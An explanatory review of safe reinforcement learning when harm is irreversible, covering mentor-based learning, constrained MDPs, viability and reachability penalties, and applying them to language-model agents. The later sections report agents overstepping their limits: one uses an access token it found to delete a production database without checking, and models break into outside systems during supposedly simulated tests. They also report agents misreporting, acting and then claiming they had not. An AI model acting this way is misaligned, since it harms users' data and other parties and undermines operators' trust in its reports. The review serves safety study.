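Unlike the methods with a safety function, this approach does not require the designers to describe the event or even think of it. But the theorems put no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and Cohen and Hutter say the calculations are practical only for very simple sets of worlds.

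### Copying the mentor in familiar states

Plaut and colleagues bound both the regret and the number of questions for an agent that has a single run without resets and may never see the same state twice. The 2024 paper had posed this as an open problem.

Their agent runs a default learning algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do. The agent treats the current state as familiar, and takes the predicted action, if the mentor chose that action when the agent asked in an earlier state within a distance ε. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. For example, if a rover asked for help beside a boulder and the mentor turned left, the rover may turn left there again without asking. If the default algorithm predicts reversing there instead, the rover has to ask again. The agent also asks at random from time to time to give the default algorithm more examples, but those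 queries don't make a state familiar.

Like ASE's analogies, this rule carries knowledge from one state to another. It works only if the mentor's answer in one state is nearly as good in a similar one, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let π(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and let P(s, a) be the probabilities of the next state after action a. For some number L and any two states s and s′,

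‖P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two actions give any outcome. If L is 2 and the states are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's answer for s′ when in s raises the chance of falling into a crater by at most 2 percentage points.

SafeOpt uses its own L to decide what is safe, so the user has to supply a value. Here L appears only in the theorem and doesn't affect the agent's behavior. The user therefore doesn't have to guess L, but also doesn't know how strong the guarantee is.

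The assumption is most demanding where the mentor switches from one action to another. Suppose the mentor turns left at one spot and right at another 10 centimetres away, and the two turns always lead to different places. The left side of the formula is then 1, so L must be at least 10 if distances are in metres. If the spots are a millimetre apart, L must be at least 1,000.

Plaut and colleagues reply to a similar difficulty with the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a good encoding would treat the two as dissimilar. The agent does not need to know the encoding, only how far the current state is from earlier ones. Still, someone has to supply a measure of distance that reflects the differences important to the mentor, and that measure may contain much of what the mentor knows.

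### Similarity is not enough

In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues study a simpler problem, in which every step carries some chance of catastrophe and the agent's only aim is to survive. They prove that if the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than T, an agent that relies on local generalization alone is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would.

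Their proof divides the states into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use an answer from one section to tell which action is safe in another. Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 100 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 495,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is about 4 in a million.

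The mentor in this example follows a separate rule in each of 10,000 places. To exclude such cases, both papers assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension d, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best predictor while it learns the mentor's policy. If the states are spread out by chance instead of chosen by an adversary, the class only needs a finite VC dimension, which is a less demanding condition.

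### From few mistakes to high reward

Plaut and colleagues prove their main result through three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first starts with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and receives the correct answer after every step. If the class has Littlestone dimension d, a suitable algorithm makes at most d mistakes, however long it runs. The reduction provides the answer only at random steps, k out of T on average, which raises the bound on the expected number of mistakes to d · T/k.

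The second reduction adds the familiarity test. The agent now makes mistakes only in familiar states, where a mistake means using an answer that the mentor gave within a distance ε. Each one costs at most L · ε, so the total expected damage is at most

D = L · ε · d · T/k.

With one-dimensional states and a million steps, the theorem sets k to about 32,000 and ε to 0.001. The agent makes at most about 32d mistakes, each with a loss of at most 0.001L, so D is about 0.03dL. The theorem uses a smaller ε for longer planned runs, so D shrinks towards zero as T grows.

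The third reduction shows that an agent with so little expected damage also earns nearly as much as the mentor. It leaves the algorithm unchanged and splits the regret into two parts:

- State-based regret is what the mentor earns in its own states, minus what it would earn in the states that the agent visits.
- Action-based regret is what the mentor would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent earns there.

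The rover that drives into the crater after 100 steps loses 900 points over 1,000 steps, compared with a mentor who stays on the plateau. Only 1 of those points is an action-based loss, because the rover drove at step 101 when the mentor would have surveyed. The other 899 are state-based, because the rover is then on the crater floor, where the mentor would earn nothing either. Comparing an agent with the mentor only from the agent's current state therefore counts just 1 of the 900 lost points.

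The action-based part is at most D. The state-based part is at most T · D, because an agent with even a small chance of leaving the mentor's path can lose the reward of every later step. Plaut and colleagues prove this using the fact that their agent never observes rewards or risks. Its behaviour cannot depend on them, so the bound on damage holds for every measure of damage that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use one that tracks where the agent's actions lead.

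### The number of questions

The final theorem states that the regret and the number of questions both grow at most as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the dimension of the state space, the number of measurements needed to describe a state. The exponent is always below 1, so both the loss per step and the share of steps with a question eventually fall towards zero. The table shows how slowly this happens, ignoring constants and logarithms.

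| Dimension n | Questions in 1,000,000 steps | Share of steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 320,000 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The bound on regret is the same fraction of the maximum reward, so with ten dimensions the agent may ask the mentor at half of its steps and still lose half of the reward. The constants can make this worse. The bound on questions includes the width of the region the agent visits, raised to the power n, so doubling the width with ten dimensions multiplies that term by 1,024. These are upper bounds, and an agent may need far fewer questions on an easy problem, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

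The agent asks so many questions because it has to consult the mentor near every kind of place it visits, and the number of small regions needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Irreversibility does not seem to be the cause. Plaut and colleagues note that the exponent is exactly the same in Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound for infinite-state MDPs in which the agent can recover from every mistake. They suggest that starting with a record of the mentor's past decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions.

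### What the mentor has to provide

An agent with a mentor doesn't need a map, a safe seed set or a way back, but it needs an answer before it acts. If a Mars rover had to wait 16.6 minutes for each answer from Earth, 32,000 questions would take about a year. Plaut and colleagues have closer supervision in mind, such as a doctor who oversees AI surgeons or a backup driver in an autonomous car. A backup driver can help only if the car recognises an unfamiliar situation early enough for the driver to respond.

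*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies a different kind of help, which arrives afterwards. It considers robots that need outside assistance to recover, for example when an arm has pushed an object off a table. The robot learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks a person to intervene only when necessary. The person who puts the object back on the table is providing a reset.

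The agent also has to know when to ask. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure distances between states perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut adds that researchers have studied such detection widely for tasks like image classification, but less for agents that act. Suppose a rover records the slope and colour of the ground but not how firm it is. Loose sand that looks like firm sand will then count as familiar, and the rover will drive onto it without asking, even though the mentor might have known to avoid it.

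Finally, success means doing nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor drives into the crater, the agent can follow with no regret. Plaut and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application. Kosoy's theorem requires a mentor who never makes a fatal mistake, but its agent can learn to perform far better than the mentor. The agent of Plaut and colleagues tolerates an imperfect mentor, but it cannot learn to do better because it never observes rewards. The mentor must also follow one fixed policy, so the theorem does not cover a person who tires or changes their mind.

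Even with a perfect mentor, low regret does not rule out a disaster. A regret of 30,000 points in a million steps could mean that the agent loses a little at every step, or that it has a 3% chance of driving into the crater near the start and otherwise runs flawlessly. The theorem does not distinguish between these cases, but the difference matters to an operator with only one rover. The expected damage shrinks as T grows, but with a ten-dimensional state space it shrinks about as slowly as the share of questions in the table.

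Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Besides the number of questions to the mentor and the need for perfect distances, they list the heavy computation, the assumption that the agent can observe the whole state, and the need to know the class of policies that contains the mentor's policy. They also want to study cautious learning without a mentor. An agent might learn from bad but not catastrophic experiences, as a person becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning.

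*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) needs no mentor in finite multichain MDPs. Its methods learn optimal policies from experience, given only the transition graph, which shows the states that each action can lead to. From this graph, a rover could tell before moving that the crater has no way out, but not how much reward the crater floor offers. It needs data from both the floor and the plateau to compare them, and a rover with only one run can't explore the crater and then return to the plateau.

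## Which guarantees survive when harm is irreversible?

The table sorts the main kinds of guarantee by how much of each one remains when the world contains a trap, which is the main question for a rover that has only one run. The last column gives an example and, in brackets, the subject of the section that describes it.

| Guarantee | What is left once a trap exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regret grows more slowly than the number of steps | Nothing, without a further assumption | UCRL2 (ordinary learning guarantees) |
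| The same, with resets | All of it, if the reset repairs the harm | Heaven or Hell in episodes (ordinary learning guarantees) |
| Asymptotic optimality | The theorem still holds, but an agent stuck in the trap also satisfies it | Inq (ordinary learning guarantees) |
| Expected cost stays within a budget | A limit on average harm, which can allow rare disasters | Constrained MDPs (this section) |
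| Safety at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ | All of it, if the user's assumptions are true | SafeMDP (making sure of a way back) |
| A chance of at least λ of getting home | A limit on the risk of each plan, but not of the whole run | Moldovan and Abbeel (getting home) |
| Low regret against a mentor | Nearly the mentor's reward, so safety depends on the mentor | Plaut and colleagues (mentors) |

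Heaven or Hell explains the results for regret and resets. Without resets, an agent that guesses wrong loses every later reward, whereas with resets it loses only the rest of one episode. Asymptotic optimality evaluates the agent only from its current situation, so the agent can still satisfy it after a wrong guess.

A guarantee of safety at every step survives when harm is irreversible, because it doesn't rely on recovering from mistakes, but the agent may earn very little reward. In the Heaven or Hell example, SafeMDP would take neither action, and Wachi and Sui remark that the safest policy is often to stay put. A mentor who knows the way to Heaven solves this problem, but an agent with a reckless mentor can have low regret and still end in disaster. Moldovan and Abbeel's λ applies to each plan separately, so small risks can add up over a run.

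*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measures how much resets matter in simulated tasks, each with a setting that makes mistakes harder to undo. In one task, a robot arm moves objects around a table, and the setting brings the goals closer to the edge. The arm cannot reach an object that falls off. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the goals approached the edge. With resets, it stayed at zero. The researchers then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but the arm could always recover them, so the runs without a shelf failed because the falls were permanent rather than because the task was hard.

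### A budget for harm

A constrained MDP gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget.

Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to do at most 1 point of damage per run on average. A robot that does 1 point of damage on every run by scraping a wall meets this limit. So does a robot that does no damage on 99 runs and 100 points on the hundredth. If 100 points means a badly injured pedestrian, the 99 runs without damage do not make up for the injury.

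Choosing the right cost can remove this problem. If the cost is 1 when a particular disaster happens and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of the disaster, and a budget of 0.01 allows a 1% chance. Moldovan and Abbeel's rule has this form because it requires a minimum probability of getting home, and a probability is an expectation. Their algorithm enforces the rule by solving a constrained MDP.

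Discounting can make a constraint much weaker. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 100-point penalty for a crash at step 500 adds only about 0.66 to the total, so a robot that is certain to crash at that step still meets a limit of 1. A limit on the average penalty per step is weaker still. One such crash in a million steps raises the average by 0.0001, and over an endless run it doesn't change the average.

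The agent also has to meet the constraint while it is learning what causes harm. According to Plaut and colleagues, some theorems for constrained MDPs assume that the agent knows exactly which actions cause catastrophe from the start. Others assume that it knows a fully safe policy and that someone resets it periodically. Practical methods often learn the constraint by violating it. Shaik and Venkataraman tested two safe-learning methods, one that penalises costs and one that switches to a recovery policy when the estimated risk is high. As mistakes became harder to undo, both methods ended in traps more often.

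### Safe for ever, but unable to return

In patch C of the five-patch world, an agent can avoid harm without being able to return. SafeMDP would keep an office robot out of a room behind a one-way door because the robot could not return, even if nothing in the room could ever damage it or anything else.

Viability is less demanding and requires only that the agent can avoid failure for ever. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that it is not enough to check that the agent has not failed yet, because an unharmed agent may already be unable to avoid failure, like a tightrope walker who has lost balance. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever.

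In a small world without chance, anyone who knows where each action leads can find the kernel by elimination. They start with all the non-failure states, remove any state where every action leads out of the set, and repeat until no more states drop out. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a spaceship hovering above the ground, with states numbered 1 to 5. State 5 is a crash. In state 4, gravity is too strong for the thrusters and the ship cannot avoid crashing, so state 4 drops out and states 1, 2 and 3 remain. In state 3, the ship can hover forever but can never return to state 1 or 2. If state 1 were SafeMDP's only seed, the ship would never enter state 3, even though state 3 is viable.

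When actions have random outcomes, researchers define viability in different ways. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires the agent to be able to avoid failure with probability 1. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the lowest achievable probability of ever failing to be zero. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a probability of at least 1 − δ of avoiding failure over a limited number of steps. If every policy has a one-in-a-million risk of failure at each step, failure is certain in the long run, so no state is viable under the first two definitions. Under the third, with a δ of 1%, every state that has not failed is viable for up to about 10,000 steps.

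Viability would also let the rover drive into the crater, where it could stay indefinitely without tipping over. Viability is therefore too weak if the operators want the rover to keep surveying the plateau, though the return condition is too strict if they only want to keep it intact. They could count getting stuck in a crater as a failure, but they would then need to know beforehand how to recognize a trap.

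One-way doors also limit what an agent can learn in a single run. If a building has two rooms that a robot can enter but not leave, the robot can explore only one of them. Yang and colleagues, whose feasible zone is a form of viability, expect exploration to stay in the connected region where it began. To explore a separate region, the agent would have to restart inside it.

Viability is also hard to learn safely. Heim and colleagues estimate how many actions in each state keep the agent viable, without a model of how the system moves. But they can't guarantee safety until the estimates converge, and their algorithm restarts from another state after each failure. They recommend the algorithm where failures are costly but not critical.

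### Home again, with the damage done

An agent can also satisfy the return condition and still do permanent harm. Suppose parts of the Martian plateau have a thin mineral crust that took thousands of years to form, and the rover's state records only its position and battery charge. If the rover crushes some crust by driving over it, then comes home and recharges, its recorded state is the same as when it left, but the crust is permanently destroyed. Viability would not prevent the damage either, because nobody listed crushed crust as a failure.

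If the designers add the crust to the state, the rover cannot return to its original state after crushing the crust, so SafeMDP forbids the drive. But they may have left out other things that matter, and to be sure they hadn't, they would have to include everything, even the tracks in the dust, the wear on each wheel, the fuel used and the time elapsed.

Once the state includes elapsed time, the rover can never return to any state, because every route leads to a later time. No new state passes SafeMDP's return test, so the certified set never grows beyond the seed. The rover can't wait in the seed either, because standing still also takes it to a later time.

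The same thing happens under Moldovan and Abbeel's rule. If an outing lasts 100 steps on average, every policy, even one that keeps the rover at home, is safe only at level 0.01, the chance that the rover is recalled before it has done anything. The return condition therefore forbids everything when the state description is complete, but a shorter description can hide permanent damage.

### Returning to a state that is good enough

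One remedy is to let the agent return to any state in a set that the user considers equivalent. For the rover, "home" could mean any state in which it is at the landing site with at least half its charge and all the crust is intact, regardless of the time or the tracks it has left. Shaik and Venkataraman use a similar idea to decide whether a simulated state is recoverable. Their test searches for a way back to the usual range of starting states rather than to one exact state.

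The equivalent states also have to respond to actions in the same way. Suppose a rover burns fuel it can't replace, and "home" means being at the landing site with any amount of fuel. A drive to a distant rock and back may work ten times and strand the rover on the eleventh. SafeMDP's map has only one result for each action in a given state, so it can't represent this change. If "home" instead requires a full tank, the rover can never leave, because it couldn't get back to that state.

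Moldovan and Abbeel leave fuel out of the state and treat a low tank as a possible reason for recalling the agent. They also mention a stricter version of their rule that requires the agent to be able to get home within a fixed number of steps. This can prevent the agent from relying on a route too long for its fuel, if the operators recall it early enough.

Grouping states does not solve the problem of the forgotten crust, because a user who does not know that the crust matters will count a state with crushed crust as equivalent to the original. Grouping removes differences the user knows to be harmless, but it cannot reveal harmful ones the user has overlooked.

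### Penalties for lost possibilities

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replace the return condition with a penalty. They compare the agent's current state s with a baseline state b, which represents what the world would otherwise have been like. Let R(x, y) be 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it cannot. In a world without chance, the simplest version of the penalty is

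(1/N) · Σ max(R(b, y) − R(s, y), 0),

where N is the number of states and the sum runs over every state y. The penalty is the share of all states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can no longer reach. The agent subtracts a multiple of this penalty from its reward.

This can solve the problem of elapsed time if the baseline is the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing. The agent cannot get back to this morning from either the actual state or the baseline, so it is penalized only for possibilities it has removed itself, not for the passing of time.

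Krakovna and colleagues found in small grid worlds that the result depends on the choice of baseline. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks.

| Baseline | Undesirable behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| The state in which the agent started | Takes the sushi off the belt so that nobody can eat it |
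| The present state if the agent had never acted | In some versions, rescues the vase for the reward, then puts it back to break |
| The present state if the agent had skipped its last action | None |

With the last baseline, the method also compares what would happen next if the agent did nothing more. Otherwise it would miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on the belt.

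A simpler penalty, which measures only how hard it is to return to the starting state, did not make the agent interfere with the sushi. The belt made that state unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices. With a complete state description, the penalty would be equally ineffective in every environment.

Relative reachability also distinguishes small harms from large ones better, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a room contains 100 vases that the agent can break but not mend. Breaking one vase makes half of all possible states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking all 100 raises it to almost 1, only about twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, perhaps with weights learned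 from human feedback.

A penalty can also be more flexible than a ban. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs. A penalized agent can break them if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. But a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty for any irreversible harm, so the method does not guarantee safety.

The experiments do not show that the method makes learning safe either. Each agent practised for 10,000 episodes, starting with random actions, so it could break many vases before it learned to avoid them. The researchers also chose the weight of the penalty using a performance measure hidden from the agent. A rover with only one run would have no such practice, and the method would still not penalise it for crushing the crust if its state did not include the crust.

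### Learning which actions cannot be undone

An agent may be able to learn from experience which changes are irreversible. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If whole vases always come before broken ones, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. If the agent walks back and forth between two rooms, the network cannot predict which visit came first, so the move is probably reversible.

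This gives an estimate of reversibility for each action. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the ideal estimate is at least half the probability that the agent, under its present policy, will return to the state in which it took the action. An estimate of 0.05 means a chance of return of at most 10%. But an agent may fail to return simply because it never tries. To rule out every way back of up to K steps, the estimate has to be below pᴷ/2, where p is the lowest probability with which the agent takes any action. If the agent has four actions and acts at random 10% of the time, p can be 0.025. For a way back of five steps, the estimate would then have to be below about 5 in a billion, which is too small to measure in practice. Users therefore have to choose a threshold by judgement.

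One version of the method penalises actions that seem irreversible, while another rejects them and makes the agent choose again. If the network has already trained on recorded runs, the second version can protect the agent from its first action onward. In some simple tasks, it produced agents that never failed. But the recordings must contain enough irreversible events, so another agent must already have caused them.

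Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, object that the network's estimates can reflect the habits of the agent that produced the data rather than facts about the world. They instead count how often the agent gets back to a state within a fixed number of steps, and they add a "rollback" that returns it to its previous state after an action that looks bad. In a simulated walk along a cliff, the combination reduced falls by more than 99.8%. Removing parts of the method in turn showed that the rollback produced most of the improvement. Because a rollback is a one-step reset, this result is better evidence for resets than for learned estimates, and a rover that has fallen cannot be reset this way.

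Shaik and Venkataraman point out another weakness of judging reversibility by the order of events. An object lying on the floor looks the same from one moment to the next, so the order of the observations doesn't show that it is permanently out of reach. But the fall itself has a clear direction in time, so a network that evaluates actions before the agent takes them could still prevent it.

Xie and colleagues train a classifier to recognize reversible states, using labels from a person or another outside source. Once a run becomes irreversible it stays that way, so a binary search can find the step where this happened. For a run of 1,000 steps, the search needs about ten labels. It finds a mistake only after the agent has made it, so someone still has to rescue the agent.

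### How small risks add up

SafeMDP's δ bounds the chance of failure over a whole run, however long, but the allowed risk of at least one failure still grows with the number of runs. If each of 100 rovers has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, each rover needs a δ of about 0.05%.

Risks at each step add up too. If the risk per step never drops below some fixed positive level, failure is eventually certain. Failure can be certain even when the risk falls towards zero. If the risk at step t is 1/t from the second step onwards, the chance of surviving to step n is 1/n, which falls to zero. If the risk is 1/t² instead, the chance of surviving never falls below one half.

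Reducing δ can widen the confidence band only slightly. Wachi and Sui set the band's width with a formula much like the newer one for SafeOpt, in which δ appears only as log(1/δ) under a square root. With the same inputs as in the SafeOpt example (B = 2, σ = 0.1 and γ = 1), reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% raises β only from about 2.36 to 2.47, so the band widens by less than 5%. The older formula that Turchetta and colleagues use for SafeMDP is more sensitive to δ. At the hundredth reading, the same change widens the band by about 84% if the B term is negligible.

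A smaller δ does not protect against a wrong model, such as one whose smoothness bounds are too low. Such errors are also unlikely to be independent, because an operator would probably give every rover the same model. If 100 rovers each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the operator loses one on average, with a 63% chance of losing at least one and almost no chance of losing more than a few. If the rovers instead share a model with a 1% chance of a fatal error, the average loss is still one rover, but there is a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 100.

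## Do these conditions hold for AI agents that act on real computer systems?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call, such as a command line, a mailbox or a database, and acts on the results. Many companies run copies of the same model, so their agents can share an error much as the hundred rovers would. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 incidents involving language-model agents. In 72 of them, an agent's own choice of action did harm in real use. No attacker was involved in 62 of those 72, and the most common harm was lost data.

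SafeMDP's conditions describe what would have to be true for these agents to try actions without doing permanent damage, even though the agents do not run it or any similar algorithm.

### A deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent was working in staging, an area for testing, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which erased the company's live data in about nine seconds. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

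The first condition to fail was that the agent knows where its actions lead. The agent treated the deletion as if it would affect only staging, but it had effects outside staging.

Whether the customer could undo a deletion depended on how it was made. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. A customer who deleted a volume from Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent instead used an access token it had found on the user's machine to send the command directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate and had no undo option. The token gave access to the whole account, and the deletion also made the customer's backups appear unavailable.

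PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept separate disaster backups. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive stepping in, after a disruption of about 30 hours. The agent could not have performed this reset itself. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API. As a further precaution, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that no identity available to an agent be able to delete both the data and its backups.

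### Safe commands and similar commands

Commands that only read information seem like a natural safe seed set. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes by how fully someone could undo their effects. They put 62% in the lowest class, which covers read-only tools, and 21.5% in the highest, which includes sending content to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with an AI's help, the new rating matched the draft for 75 and was higher for 67.

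Even reading data can do harm. A database query that starts with SELECT, the command for reading data, may call a function that changes something. *InfraBench* (2026) includes a repair task in which opening a damaged database can trigger an automatic process that removes the pages needed to repair it. An agent can also read a confidential file harmlessly and then leak it in its next message. Whether the message is safe depends on what the agent did earlier, so a fixed list of safe actions is not enough, as Moldovan and Abbeel argued for MDPs. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore moves sending tools into the highest class once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list.

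SafeOpt and SafeMDP enlarge their seed sets by assuming that safety changes gradually, but this doesn't hold for computer commands. Suppose a user can tolerate losing 1,000 files. The command `rm -r reports/old` deletes a folder of 10 files, and `rm -r reports` deletes its parent, which holds 10,000. The commands differ by four characters, so a Lipschitz constant would have to allow a change of about 2,500 files per character. The first command is 990 files under the limit, so it could only certify commands within 0.4 characters of it, and any other command differs by at least one.

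A distance based on the files that two commands affect would work better, but the agent would need to know those files before running either command. It can sometimes find out from a dry run, which shows what a command would do without doing it. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) lists several dry-run commands, some of which differ by only one letter from the command they preview. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean -f` would delete.

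The same command can also have different effects in different projects. Wang and colleagues recreated an incident from July 2025 in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database. In their version, the agent fixes a bug and can check its work by running `make test`. This command deletes 1,206 production records if the tests share a database with the live site, but does no damage if they use a temporary one. An agent that has run the command safely a hundred times in one project has learned little about whether it is safe in the next, unless its description of the state includes which database the tests use.

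Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications, nearly all with a matched control that removed only the cause blamed in the original report. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, and in at most 1% of control sessions. Harm depended far more on the situation in which a command was issued than on which model issued it, since differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm and differences between the models explained 2%.

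### Does the agent know what a command will do?

Documentation describes what a command does in general, but an agent also needs to know what the command will do on the particular system it is using. Fortune (2026) describes an engineer whose coding agent erased a live website and its database because a setup mistake on a new laptop had made the software misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete.

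Agents can also take harmful steps when they already have information about the hazard. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions from two models. In 64 of them, the agent had already read an output that showed the hazard. The agent's own text did not name the hazard before the harmful step in any of the 164 sessions.

They then added a warning to each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests drop the production database. In replications where the models had usually caused harm, the rate of harm had been between 85% and 98%. With the warning, it fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other four models. With a note that gave the fact but not the consequence, it stayed at 58% or more. The warning is an easy fix, but someone has to know about the hazard to write it.

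People can also be wrong about whether a reset is available. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Restarting a test could not undo what the models had done to other companies' systems.

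### What engineers use in place of a way back

Software engineers have several substitutes for returnability. Some restore an earlier state, while others only make a mistake less likely.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot and rollback | Saves files, a database or a whole machine, and restores the copy later | Undo changes to anything in the copy | Recall a message, a payment or leaked data |
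| Transaction | Holds a group of changes back until all conditions are met | Cancel unfinished changes inside the system | Cancel effects that have already left the system |
| Compensating action | Offsets one action with another, such as a refund | Reduce the harm from a payment or booking | Restore lost time, or force others to cooperate |
| Delayed deletion | Keeps deleted data for a waiting period | Undo a deletion that someone notices in time | Help after the period ends, or on a route that skips it |
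| Dry run | Shows the expected effects first | Prevent mistakes that the preview reveals | Undo anything, or reveal effects missing from the preview |
| Confirmation | Waits for a person to approve the step | Prevent mistakes that the person recognises | Undo a step that the person wrongly approved |

Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An email fails the third requirement once it reaches its recipient. A payment usually fails the second as well, because someone else has to return the money. If an agent leaks a password, the owner can change it, but nobody can make a leaked medical record private again.

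SafeMDP's return test resembles the first two requirements. It covers the third only if the state description includes what other people know, which no designer could list in full. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) adds another kind of permanent harm, in which an agent changes a setting without a required approval. The agent can easily change the setting back, but it will still have made the original change without approval.

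In an MDP with a single agent, getting back to the starting state counts as success, but when other people use the same system, it can do new harm. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let another writer change it afterwards, and then restored the agent's snapshot. This brought back the original file and erased the other writer's work. A method that merged the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's work when the two were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

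A backup can also be empty. In one of Wang and colleagues' replications, the agent copies a folder and then deletes the original. The copies pass the user's check, but they are only placeholders for files stored in iCloud. Two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, lost the files in all six sessions.

An agent's context is much easier to roll back than the effects of its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always return the context to an earlier point by cutting off the later text. If this happens after a payment, the agent may lose its record of the payment and pay again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), an agent's work becomes final only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls it back or compensates for it.

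*POLAR* (2026) comes closest to SafeMDP's return test. As Waghmare and Sufi describe it, the system looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed call, and rejects the call if it is not reversible enough. Unlike SafeMDP, POLAR has no complete map of possible moves to search.

In Wang and colleagues' tests of confirmation, a simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, and none of the five models caused harm in 27 sessions each. But confirmation also left work unfinished. One model completed 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any safeguard. Real users may approve requests without reading them, especially if there are many. In 1,209 recorded runs with no attack, Waghmare and Sufi's system would have asked for approval 1,904 times.

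### Do agents hold back, and can they recover?

An agent that recognised irreversible steps by itself would need fewer of these safeguards. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and refuse or ask about the other, which differs by a single change, such as a contradictory instruction. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%.

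The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, the models went ahead and then said they hadn't. Some changes in these tasks could be undone, so the results measure caution about changes in general rather than recognition of irreversible ones. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

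In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated phone, banking and app tasks, restored the situation just after each error, and let 12 models continue from there. A recovery was complete if the agent repaired the error, left protected data intact and finished the task. If there was a user, the agent also had to tell them about the error.

| Help given to the agent | Best model | All models |
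|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 15% | 2% |
| Location of the error | 16% | 2% |
| Repair guidance | 27% | 5% |

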